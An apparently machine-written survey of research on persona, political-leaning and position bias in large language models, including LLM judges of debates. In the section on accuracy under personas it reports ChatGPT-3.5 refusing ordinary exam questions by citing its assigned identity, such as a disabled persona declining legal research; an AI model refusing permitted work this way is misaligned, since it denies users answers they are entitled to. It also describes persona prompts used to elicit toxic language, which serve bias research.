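# Persona, political and position bias in large language models, and how judging a debate differs

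## Three kinds of bias and how they are tested

Bias in a large language model is a consistent tilt in its output that the task does not justify. Researchers have found many such biases, and three of them each have their own body of research. Persona bias is a change in how harmful or accurate a model's answers are when a user tells it to adopt an identity. Political leaning is a consistent tilt towards one side of political disputes. Position bias is a change in the model's choice caused by where an option appears in its input. All three could affect a model judging who won a debate, which involves both an argument over values and a choice between two sides.

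### The models and what goes into them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The text a user supplies is the prompt. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025), the prompt contains the sentence "John seems happy today", then a question about whether it is grammatical, then the word "Answer:". If "Yes" is the most probable continuation, "Yes" is the model's answer.

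The model therefore receives the question, the evidence and the instructions as one sequence, and anything in that sequence, including the order of its parts, can shift the probabilities. Xiao and Zhu warn that rearranging the sentences of a prompt may be enough to change the output.

In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous amount of unlabelled text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives higher probability to the words that come next. The model can pick up regularities in the text's opinions as well as in its grammar and facts. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on a far smaller set of requests paired with suitable responses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, and it becomes able to follow requests that were not in the set. Developers commonly add another round of training on people's ratings of the model's responses.

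A prompt can also assign a role. One of the textbook's templates opens with a statement that the model is a computer scientist, followed by a request to explain a concept to a ten-year-old. This kind of text often goes in a system prompt, which comes before the user's own words. When the role is an identity, such as "a lifelong Democrat" or "a person with a primary school education", researchers call it a persona. A persona adds text for the model to continue from and leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

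Prompts can also ask for reasoning. Xiao and Zhu report a 2022 result by Kojima and colleagues, who raised models' scores on several reasoning tasks by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Many newer models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

An LLM judge is a model that scores texts or chooses between them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two set-ups.

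In direct assessment, the judge gives a single response an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* uses, the judge receives an instruction and two responses and picks the better one. One of the two responses has to come first in the prompt.

Judges of this kind now assign benchmark scores, select training data, supply the reward signal when developers train other models, and inform decisions about deployment, according to *SANE* (2026), which presents a method for testing them. A bias in the judge can therefore carry over into the models it helps train.

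### Where the grouping comes from

The grouping of persona, political and positional bias comes from one sentence in the introduction to *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024). The sentence lists all three as biases that earlier research had found in LLMs, with one 2023 paper cited for each. Liu, Liu and He then turned to debate, which they called relatively unexplored, and studied how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pick the winner of an online debate and what distorts their verdicts.

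On persona bias, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?* that the harmfulness of a chatbot's replies varies with the identity it adopts. On political bias, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) scored models on a social and an economic axis in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, and traced how political leanings in training text carry over into the detection of hate speech and misinformation. On position bias, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that swapping the order of two answers could reverse a model judge's verdict.

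These findings share a method of testing, though Liu and colleagues did not argue that they belong together. The model's role differs between the studies. It is a speaker in the persona study, a respondent and then a classifier in the political study, and a judge only in the position study.

### Change one thing and keep the rest

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the test in general form. Take a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews, change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and see whether the rating moves. It shouldn't. To write this down, let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′ (leaving aside cases of zero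 probability),

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)).

Persona bias and position bias are failures of this equation. Political leaning fits it less neatly, for reasons that come up below.

A test for bias also has to account for chance. An LLM may draw its next token at random from the probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can give different verdicts without any bias. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of how reliable judges are on individual items, sets the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. A researcher can also repeat each prompt many times and compare averages. Even then, one changed verdict shows only that the feature affected that item. Many items are needed to show that the effect has a consistent direction.

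Deciding what "should not matter" is harder. The equation does not determine whether a dependence is spurious, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge that for each use. The reasons why something should not matter are quite different for each of the three biases.

| Bias | Feature changed | Output measured | Why it should not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona bias | The identity in the prompt | Share of harmful replies, or accuracy | The task does not depend on who is answering |
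| Political leaning | The partisan slant of the training text | Questionnaire scores, or classification errors | A model that serves everyone should not favour one side |
| Position bias | The slot that each option occupies | The verdict | An answer is no better for coming first |

All three biases can occur in one prompt, as in this invented debate on whether public schools should require uniforms. Ana, arguing Pro, says uniforms spare poorer families from competing over clothes. Ben, arguing Con, replies that those families must now buy a uniform as well as ordinary clothes, and that pupils lose a harmless form of self-expression. Ana answers that schools can run second-hand exchanges. Ben closes by pointing out that she has not addressed self-expression.

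An LLM judge reads all four speeches. Its prompt opens with "You are a lifelong Democrat" and ends with "Who won? Answer Pro or Con." The judge may also have a political leaning from its training. A researcher can change "Democrat" to "Republican", use a model with a different leaning, or write "Con or Pro" in the last line, without changing Ana's or Ben's speeches. If the verdict changes, the speeches are not the cause. Whether the change is a fault depends on which of the three the researcher altered.

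### Position has the strongest case

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* includes a clear test for position bias. The task is to give two rhymes for "Moon". One response, "Soon, Loon", appears as Response A in the original prompt and as Response B after the swap. The task, the criterion and the meaning of the labels stay the same, so "Soon, Loon" is no better in one position than in the other.

If a judge contradicts itself when the two responses are swapped, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Recent LLM judges still do this. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising inside chatbot responses, eight LLM judges compared pairs of responses in both orders. A consistent judge would reverse its A and B decisions after the swap and keep its ties. The judges failed to do so 31.40% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge failed 24.36% of the time. However, *On the Position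 Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models and longer reasoning reduce position bias considerably.

The argument depends on the two answers being independent. Ana's and Ben's speeches aren't independent, because Ben's closing speech replies to Ana, and putting it before hers would produce a different and rather confusing debate. The researcher can safely swap the order of "Pro or Con" in the final line, but not the order of the speeches.

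### A persona is supposed to change something

When a user asks a model to answer as a pirate, its tone can properly change, and so can its opinions if the user wants to hear what such a person might think. Wan and colleagues therefore claim only that adopting a persona should not lead a model to produce harmful language, or to encourage harm and stereotypes in what the user has written. Their objection is moral, unlike the objection to position bias, which is closer to a logical one.

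Testing how personas affect accuracy requires separating relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that most did not do this systematically. They proposed three rules for how personas should affect performance. A model given the persona of an expert in the subject should do at least as well as it does with no persona. An irrelevant attribute, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference. A relevant attribute, such as level of education, should move performance in the expected direction.

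Under these rules, a drop in accuracy is not always a bias. A model that scores lower in mathematics after being told "You are uneducated" has arguably done what the prompt asked, but being told "Your favourite color is green" should not lower its score. Across nine models and 27 tasks, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that such irrelevant details could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

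In the school uniform debate, whether a changed verdict is bias depends on what the user wanted to know, and the prompt could be almost the same either way. Suppose the verdict changes from Con to Pro when the lifelong Democrat becomes a lifelong Republican. If the user wanted to know who argued better, the change is bias, because party membership is no reason for a different winner. But if the user wanted to predict how Republicans in the audience would vote, a judge whose verdict never changed might be useless.

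### Politics has no agreed zero

A swap test compares two orders, and a persona test can use the model without a persona as its baseline. Tests of political leaning have no comparable reference point. Feng and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, which converts 62 answers into two scores between −10 and 10. A score of zero means only that the weighted answers cancel out, so it doesn't show that a model is neutral.

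Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no neutral point exists, because moderate views are also a political position and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They think developers can only approximate neutrality, and they list eight ways of doing so, including refusing to answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also aims for approximate neutrality, using editorial standards drawn from interviews with senior experts. However, it counts refusing to engage with a perspective the user asked for as a failure of neutrality, so the two schemes could give the same refusal different ratings.

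In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral response as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. They observe that nobody has argued that the zero point of a political test is neutral, or that the spread of public opinion is. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate responses on 20 issues. The default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, and Grok's did not. Balanced approval is a better measure than distance from a questionnaire's zero point, since it at least captures something that people on both sides care about. Requiring equal approval is still a choice, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some might prefer approval in proportion to the size of each side.

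Feng and colleagues tested the effect of partisan training text without having to define the political centre. They trained copies of the same model on texts of different partisan slant and kept the later training data and the settings the same. If two copies then classify the same post differently, the partisan text is the cause, but the difference does not show which copy is neutral.

In the uniform debate, political bias is the hardest of the three to isolate. A researcher cannot turn Ana's speech into a Con speech without changing its arguments, because the arguments make it Pro. A single Con verdict doesn't reveal a leaning either, since Ben may have argued better. The researcher therefore needs many debates with known results. Liu and colleagues assembled a balanced set in which each side won equally often, so that a surplus of Pro or Con verdicts could not come from the mix of winners.

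### Passing the test is not enough

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that invariance is only half of what a judge needs, since a thermometer welded to one reading is also perfectly invariant. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the right answer, and it should change when the right answer changes. They measure the two separately. S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. They prove that neither number limits the other.

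They then tested seven judges on deciding whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence. A meaningful edit might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, they kept the same verdict under almost all the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319).

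Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. *SANE* gives the example of formatting, which may be irrelevant when judging whether a text is faithful to its source but directly relevant when judging whether it looks professional.

A judge that answers "Pro" to every debate would pass both tests, although it is as biased towards one side as a judge can be. It names Ana whether the persona is a Democrat or a Republican, and whether the last line reads "Pro or Con" or "Con or Pro", so its verdict never changes. To detect this bias, a researcher has to edit the speeches by removing Ana's argument about poorer families, and see whether she still wins with only the second-hand exchanges.

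## Harmful language that varies with an assigned identity

Persona bias originally meant that a chatbot produces offensive or hateful text more often under one assigned identity than under another. Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*. They tested two small chatbots, Blender and DialoGPT, by putting a line such as "I am a woman" before the user's message. They tried 17 identities and ran four pass-or-fail tests on the replies.

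Personas made both chatbots look safer. Blender passed 68.3% of the time on average with no persona and at least 83.9% with any of the 17 personas. Most of the gain came from a single test, which failed any reply that used a gendered pronoun for a worker whose gender the user had not mentioned. When asked for a chef's name, Blender without a persona answered "I don't know his name" and failed. With a persona, it talked about its own poor cooking and passed because it used no pronoun for the chef.

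Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) got nearly the opposite result in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. They gave ChatGPT 90 personas, mostly historical figures, and scored its replies with Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Average toxicity was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person".

The prompts explain part of this. The main analysis used requests such as "Say something bad about" a country or a religion, so the model was told both to be a bad person and to say something bad. With the plain request "Say something about", average toxicity across personas fell from 0.28 to 0.17. Deshpande and colleagues also asked an older model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and the answers correlated with toxicity at 0.7, so ChatGPT was to a fair extent imitating people according to their reputations.

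### Five tests and 162 personas

To cover more identities and more kinds of harm, Wan and colleagues redefined persona bias as the sensitivity of a model's harmful behaviour to the persona it adopts, and compiled UniversalPersona, a list of 162 personas. Generic personas stand for a group, such as "an Asian person", while specific personas are individuals or exact jobs, such as "Yumi", "Adolf Hitler" or "orthodontist". The list covers gender, race, sexual orientation, religion, political ideology, disability, social class, education and profession.

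For most of the models, the prompt began "Speak like", followed by the persona, a request for a one-sentence reply, and a line of dialogue. The reply could do harm through harmful expression, where the model's own words are offensive or hateful, or through harmful agreement, where the model goes along with a harmful remark from the user. The first three metrics below measure expression and the last two measure agreement.

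| Metric | Prompts | What scores the reply | The reply passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 1,500 lines of conversation and 1,000 pieces of web text, half of them toxic | A list of offensive phrases and an offensiveness classifier | It is not offensive |
| Toxic continuation | 1,000 highly toxic pieces of web text | Perspective API | Its toxicity is below 0.5 |
| Regard | The 1,000 half-toxic pieces of web text | A classifier of the respect shown to a group | Regard is positive or neutral |
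| Stereotype agreement | 500 stereotyped statements | A sentiment classifier | Sentiment is negative or neutral |
| Toxic agreement | The 1,000 highly toxic pieces of web text | The same sentiment classifier | Sentiment is negative or neutral |

Each persona therefore gets five pass rates, and a higher rate means less harm.

### The Harmful Difference Score

To compare models, Wan and colleagues reduced all these pass rates to one number. Write Sᵢ(M, pⱼ) for the pass rate of model M on metric i with persona pⱼ. The Macro Harmful Difference Score takes the variance across personas for each metric and averages the five variances:

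Macro HDS = (1/5) Σᵢ Varⱼ(Sᵢ(M, pⱼ)).

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here is an invented example with two metrics and three personas.

| | Teacher | Pirate | Nurse | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, offensiveness | 90 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 200 |
| Model A, stereotype agreement | 77 | 80 | 83 | 80 | 6 |
| Model B, offensiveness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
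| Model B, stereotype agreement | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Model A scores (200 + 6) / 2 = 103, almost entirely because of the pirate's bad language. Model B fails four times out of five whatever its persona, so its variance is zero and it gets the best possible score, 0. A persona 20 points safer than the average also adds exactly as much to the score as one 20 points more harmful. The score is only meaningful alongside the pass rates, which Wan and colleagues also report.

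### Which persona mattered more than having one

The four models were ChatGPT in its GPT-3.5 version, Blender, and two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. All four are now outdated, so their scores don't show how a current chatbot would behave. ChatGPT was the most sensitive, with a Macro HDS of 97.36. Alpaca scored 60.97, Blender 30.67 and Vicuna 8.62. The square root of each score gives the typical distance of a model's pass rates from their mean, which was about 10 percentage points for ChatGPT and about 3 for Vicuna.

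Vicuna was the most consistent model but not the safest. With no persona, it passed the toxic continuation test 80.61% of the time, compared with 91.80% for ChatGPT.

Adding a persona changed the results little on average. The mean pass rate for stereotype agreement was 61.11% without personas and 60.77% with them. Offensiveness, regard and toxic agreement also changed by only about a point, the first two in the safer direction. The pass rate for toxic continuation fell more, from 87.63% to 83.09%, but most of that drop came from Alpaca, which passed 83.50% of the time without a persona and at most 78.10% with one.

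The differences between personas were much larger. On toxic continuation, ChatGPT passed 96.00% of the time as a White person and 73.95% as a Black person. It passed 96.70% of the time as a middle-class person and 67.00% as a lower-class person. These are the most worrying results in the study, because asking a model to speak like a member of one of these groups is not asking it to be abusive.

Some of the gap may still come from the scoring tools. Sheng and colleagues noticed that Blender's Black persona scored badly on offensiveness, and that its replies included "I have many black friends". They suspected the classifier was flagging phrases that might be offensive from an outsider but perhaps not from a Black speaker.

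### What the scores pick up besides harm

Agreement is the hardest part to measure because the classifier behind both agreement metrics detects positive sentiment, and a cheerful reply doesn't always express agreement. On stereotype agreement, ChatGPT passed 79.4% of the time as Adolf Hitler, 20.4% with the persona "christianity" and 14% as a marketer. The gap between Hitler and the marketer more plausibly comes from ChatGPT writing Hitler as angry and marketers as upbeat than from its Hitler agreeing with stereotypes less often.

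Sheng and colleagues had checked a similar shortcut with a different sentiment tool. The shortcut matched human annotators' judgements of agreement 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.51. Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance and equals 1 when every judgement matches.

This matters for the headline score because the two agreement metrics supply 55% of ChatGPT's total. Averaging only the other three metrics gives ChatGPT 72.4, Alpaca 51.0, Blender 19.6 and Vicuna 4.5, so the models' ranking doesn't change. But agreement is the part of the study closest to judging a debate, where the model has to accept or reject someone else's argument, and it has the weakest measurement.

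The score also depends on the list of personas. Of the 162, 67 are jobs or lines of work, and a list with more dictators and fewer jobs would give a different variance for the same model. One persona, "sewer", accounts for over a third of ChatGPT's variance on offensiveness. ChatGPT passed offensiveness only 48.42% of the time with this persona, while no other persona fell below 76%. The word is listed as a profession and presumably means a person who sews, but ChatGPT most likely wrote as a drain.

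Each pass rate for stereotype agreement comes from 500 replies, so at a pass rate of 65%, random sampling could also add up to about 4.6 to the variance. That is small next to ChatGPT's variance of 200.58 on this metric, but it is a fifth of Vicuna's 22.65.

Wan and colleagues also tested StableLM and Falcon but excluded them for evading questions. Even without a persona, StableLM gave evasive answers 17.6% of the time and Falcon 1.7%. Excluding them is reasonable, because a model that refuses everything avoids harm but isn't useful. However, refusing is one of the main ways a model can avoid harm under a hateful persona, so the study provides little evidence about models that rely on it.

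"Speak like Adolf Hitler" is partly a request for hateful speech. A model that had the same pass rate for Hitler as for a nurse would score better but imitate Hitler less accurately. Wan and colleagues' rule that no persona should lead to harm is reasonable for a product, but a model that breaks it when imitating Hitler shows weak safeguards more than prejudice. This objection is stronger against Deshpande and colleagues, whose largest effects came from personas such as "a bad person". In Wan and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's variance was 164.10 across religions and 112.46 across professions, but only 59.15 across the political personas, which include most of the hateful figures.

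### The effect in later models

Personas still raise toxicity in some newer models, but the size of the increase varies widely. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, translated personas from the 2023 ChatGPT study and tested them on four Chinese models, collecting more than 1.4 million texts. They divided the toxicity of each persona's output by the model's toxicity with no persona. When Qwen was asked to say something toxic, a "hateful" persona gave a median ratio of about 9.4. In Hunyuan, which refused far more often, the ratios usually stayed between 1 and 1.3 even for strongly negative personas.

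The largest ratio, above 40, came from Ernie with a "dreadful" persona. However, Ernie's toxicity without a persona was close to zero, so even a small increase would give a large ratio.

*Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines prejudiced answers rather than rude ones. One question asked whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs, and allowed the models not to choose. Without an assigned role, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B both declined to choose. When told "Suppose you are an Architect", GPT-4o-mini chose the Asian architects and Llama chose the European ones.

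The full test put 33,000 questions to ten models under 550 assigned roles. Removing the role reduced the number of biased answers by 23.8% on average, so roles increased bias, but the models still gave more than three quarters as many biased answers without them. The test was also designed to elicit bias, since an LLM chose roles that it rated as more likely to discriminate and then wrote questions to bring the discrimination out.

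Assigning a model a neutral role may not affect its bias. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in fictional people that models invented. Telling the models to act as an expert in user research made no statistically significant difference on any dimension of bias it measured.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) partly explains why roles differ. The researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role while answering a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. They also measured how far the role moved the model's internal activity from its default character as a helpful assistant. Roles further from the default tended to give more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel", although both were about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character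 then affects how many the model gives.

### Whether a kinder persona makes a fairer model

If a nasty persona makes a model behave worse, a nice one might make it behave better, and assigning one takes only a system prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, found some support for this. They assigned personality traits to three models and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. They used only the questions whose context doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". A score of 0 means no tilt towards stereotypes, and 100 means every answer follows one.

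A highly agreeable persona lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 1.55 to 0.54 but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 70B, whose score went from 1.50 to 1.54. A disagreeable persona raised the scores to 3.39 and 6.41 respectively, so in these results it was easier to make a model worse than to make it better.

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, asked whether such personas reduce bias or only change the tone. If a model writes about two groups with average sentiment of 0.2 and 0.4, and a kind persona raises these to 0.5 and 0.7, the text is warmer about both groups but the gap between them is still 0.2. Feng et al. measured this gap in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 12 personas that each turned one trait up or down, and for four kinds of social group.

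Personas often changed the tone but usually not the gap between groups. Only a small minority of the 144 combinations showed a statistically reliable change, and about seven would do so by chance alone. In GPT-4o-mini, some personas narrowed the gap between racial groups by about 0.1, and others widened the gap between religious groups by about as much. In Llama, a disagreeable persona widened the gap between genders by 0.28. Scores on a word-association test started close to the maximum level of stereotyping, and personas hardly changed them. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that personas redistribute bias, fits only a few of the combinations.

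They also ran BBQ and found that personas either did not change bias or increased it, which seems to contradict the 2025 result. But the two studies disagree even without a persona. For GPT-4o-mini on questions about physical appearance, the 2026 study reports a score of 70.0 and Wang and colleagues report 0.76, although both used the same model, benchmark and formula. Until someone explains this difference, neither BBQ result is good evidence about whether personas help, and the measurements of tone are a better guide.

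GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so this recent study is partly about an old model. The study tested traits such as agreeableness and honesty, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether the findings also hold for a persona with a name, a gender and other social attributes.

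## Answers that get worse under an assigned identity

A persona can also make a model less accurate. In this second sense, persona bias is a drop in the share of correct answers when the assigned identity is irrelevant to the questions. This drop can be measured more reliably than harmfulness because measuring accuracy requires only an answer key, while Wan and colleagues needed classifiers to decide whether a reply was harmful. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of this effect, and it mainly tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5.

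### Nineteen personas and 24 datasets

The 19 personas covered disability, religion, race, gender and politics, with examples such as "a physically-disabled person", "an Atheist person" and "a lifelong Republican". The 24 datasets held about 4,200 questions. Twenty-two of the datasets came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects such as law, medicine and physics. The other two tested Python programming and reasoning about sport. Gupta and colleagues see no good reason for a model to score lower on any of the datasets under any of these personas.

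The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, using three wordings. The first began "You are", named the persona and added "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The second began "Adopt the identity of" and required answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". The third began "Take the role of" and told the model to stay "true to the characteristics and attributes of this role".

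Each accuracy figure averages nine runs, three per wording, because the answers varied a little even at temperature zero. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with no persona and with "Human" and "Average Human" as the persona. Accuracy did not differ significantly between "Human" and no persona, so merely including a persona instruction doesn't lower scores.

### How far accuracy fell

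The drops below are relative. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, that is 20 percentage points but a relative drop of 33%.

ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. Its score as a religious person was more than 35% below the "Human" baseline on average and 69% below it on college chemistry. It showed no significant overall drop as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person.

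Political identity also changed answers to nonpolitical questions. The Donald Trump supporter persona scored 48.6% lower than the Barack Obama supporter persona on Python programming and 27% lower on a dataset of moral scenarios. The gap between the lifelong Republican and lifelong Democrat personas was smaller, with the Republican scoring 14% lower on programming and 16.7% lower on professional law.

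Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as biased if performance dropped on at least one dataset, and 80% of the personas met that criterion in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. With 24 datasets, a single drop could be due to chance, so the number of datasets with a drop is more informative. Performance fell significantly on at least 20 datasets for each of the disabled, religious and atheist personas, but on only four for the African persona.

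For GPT-4-Turbo the share was much lower, at 42% (five of 12 personas), but the figure isn't quite comparable because it comes from one wording and one run, and counts differences in accuracy over all the datasets together. The effects were also smaller, although the Trump supporter still scored 15% below the Obama supporter on some datasets. Newer versions were not always better, since the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse than its "Human" baseline with all 12 personas. All these models are now old, so the study shows that the effect can be large but doesn't establish its size in current models.

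### Refusals and silent errors

Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals that cited the persona. Given the persona of a physically disabled person, ChatGPT-3.5 declined a law question on the grounds that it was "unable to physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research". Given the persona of an African person, it declined a question on the grounds that it was "not familiar with the technical details of virtual memory". Such refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious one and 35% for the atheist one. They made up less than 11% for personas defined by politics, race or gender.

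The remaining errors are harder to notice because the model gives an ordinary-looking but wrong answer. To isolate them, Gupta and colleagues compared each pair of personas only on questions that the model had attempted under both. The disability gap shrank but did not disappear, and the Trump supporter persona still scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona on college mathematics. That figure is uncertain, since it comes from one wording and one run on a dataset of 99 questions. But refusals were too rare among the political personas to account for most of their errors.

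A wrong answer about contract law is harder to notice than a refusal, because a user who sees only one persona's answers has nothing to compare it with.

### Whether the prompt invites the drop

A sceptic could say the model only did as it was told, since one of the wordings asks it to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

Results with the other two wordings partly resolve this, because they show that the phrase about knowledge and abilities isn't necessary for the effect. In a later experiment, Gupta and colleagues used only "Take the role of" as the base prompt, and the physically disabled persona still scored 70.6% below the able-bodied one on high school world history. When they tested the other models, they used only "Adopt the identity of" and again found drops.

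The wording seems to affect the size of the drop. Under "Take the role of", the disability gap was 37.5% in college mathematics and 26.1% in college physics, compared with 53.3% and 48.5% averaged over all three wordings. All three press the model to stick closely to the persona, so a casual one-line persona could cause a smaller drop. A bare "You are" followed by the persona was among ten candidate wordings, but not among the three used in the main study.

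The stronger reply is that a faithful imitation would not score lower. Physical disability doesn't reduce a person's knowledge of world history. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly whether a disabled or an able-bodied person is better at mathematics, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. By that answer, the two personas should have scored the same.

Gupta and colleagues read the contradiction as deep-rooted bias under a veneer of fairness. It also fits a narrower reading, in which training taught the model to reject the stereotype when a question names it but did not stop it from writing a stereotyped character. On either reading, the lower score is not an accurate portrayal of the identity. A persona that was both physically disabled and religious scored higher than either identity alone, which is hard to explain if the model treats each one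 as a real limit on ability. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that personas also do not reliably bring models' answers to the World Values Survey closer to those of real people.

### Instructions meant to remove the gap

Gupta and colleagues tested 12 additions to the prompt on two pairs of personas, using four datasets for each pair. The table shows the average relative drop across the four datasets for some of these additions.

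| Addition to the prompt | Disabled below able-bodied | Religious below atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Refusing is not acceptable, however hard the question | 26% | 46% |
| Don't make stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| The persona is "an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
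| The persona has a named profession, such as "physicist" | 6% | 1% |

The researchers concluded that general instructions had minimal or no effect, but the averages were uneven. Telling the model to treat the role as fully competent nearly halved the disability gap but widened the gap between the religious and atheist personas, so a developer could not rely on it. None of the general instructions came close to removing both gaps.

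Naming a profession worked much better. "A physically-disabled historian" did almost as well in history as an able-bodied one. However, the developer has to know the subject in advance, which is possible for an exam but usually not for a chatbot.

### Expert personas

Although the word "physicist" can restore accuracy that a persona has taken away, *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas, which many prompting guides recommend, do not reliably help a model that has no other persona. The study tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often lowered accuracy.

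Luz de Araujo and colleagues found slightly better results. Accuracy improved or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of their tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The worst case was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 when assigned very narrow specialisms, which did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that a persona's effect depends on the task. They wrote eight expert personas and four behavioural ones, such as a safety monitor, each in three lengths. They tested knowledge with MMLU and open-ended answers with MT-Bench, whose eight categories include writing, coding and mathematics. Another LLM scored the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The results for matching expert personas on MMLU and writing were as follows.

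| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | Writing, no persona | Writing, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.05 | 7.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.35 | 7.20 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 7.95 | 7.70 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 7.60 | 6.25 |

Accuracy on MMLU fell in all five models when they were given a persona. In a separate comparison of persona lengths, the score was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B answered a probability question about two dice correctly by default but got it wrong when assigned the persona of a mathematics expert.

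The other half of their claim, that expert personas help with writing, is weaker. They report that long personas raised scores in writing, role-play and three other categories, and give the example of an email to a supervisor that scored 9 with a writing persona and 7 without. But the writing score fell in four of the five models. The gain in safety is clearer. A model given a safety monitor persona refused 70.9% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, up from 53.2%.

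The very large MMLU drops may not reflect lost knowledge either. When assigned an expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Some of its answers may have been in a form that the scoring method could not parse. Its MMLU score averaged over all 12 personas, most of which did not match the subject, was 49.1%, nearly as low as with the matching expert. The presence of a block of persona text seems to have caused most of the drop, whatever expertise the text described.

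### Personas without role-play

Two 2026 studies avoid the objection that the model may only be playing the role it was told to play, because neither tells the model to adopt an identity. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They found neurons that were more active for text showing a personality trait, such as extraversion, than for text showing its opposite. They then boosted or suppressed those neurons while the model answered questions from six benchmarks. They tested high and low versions of five traits, for ten conditions in all.

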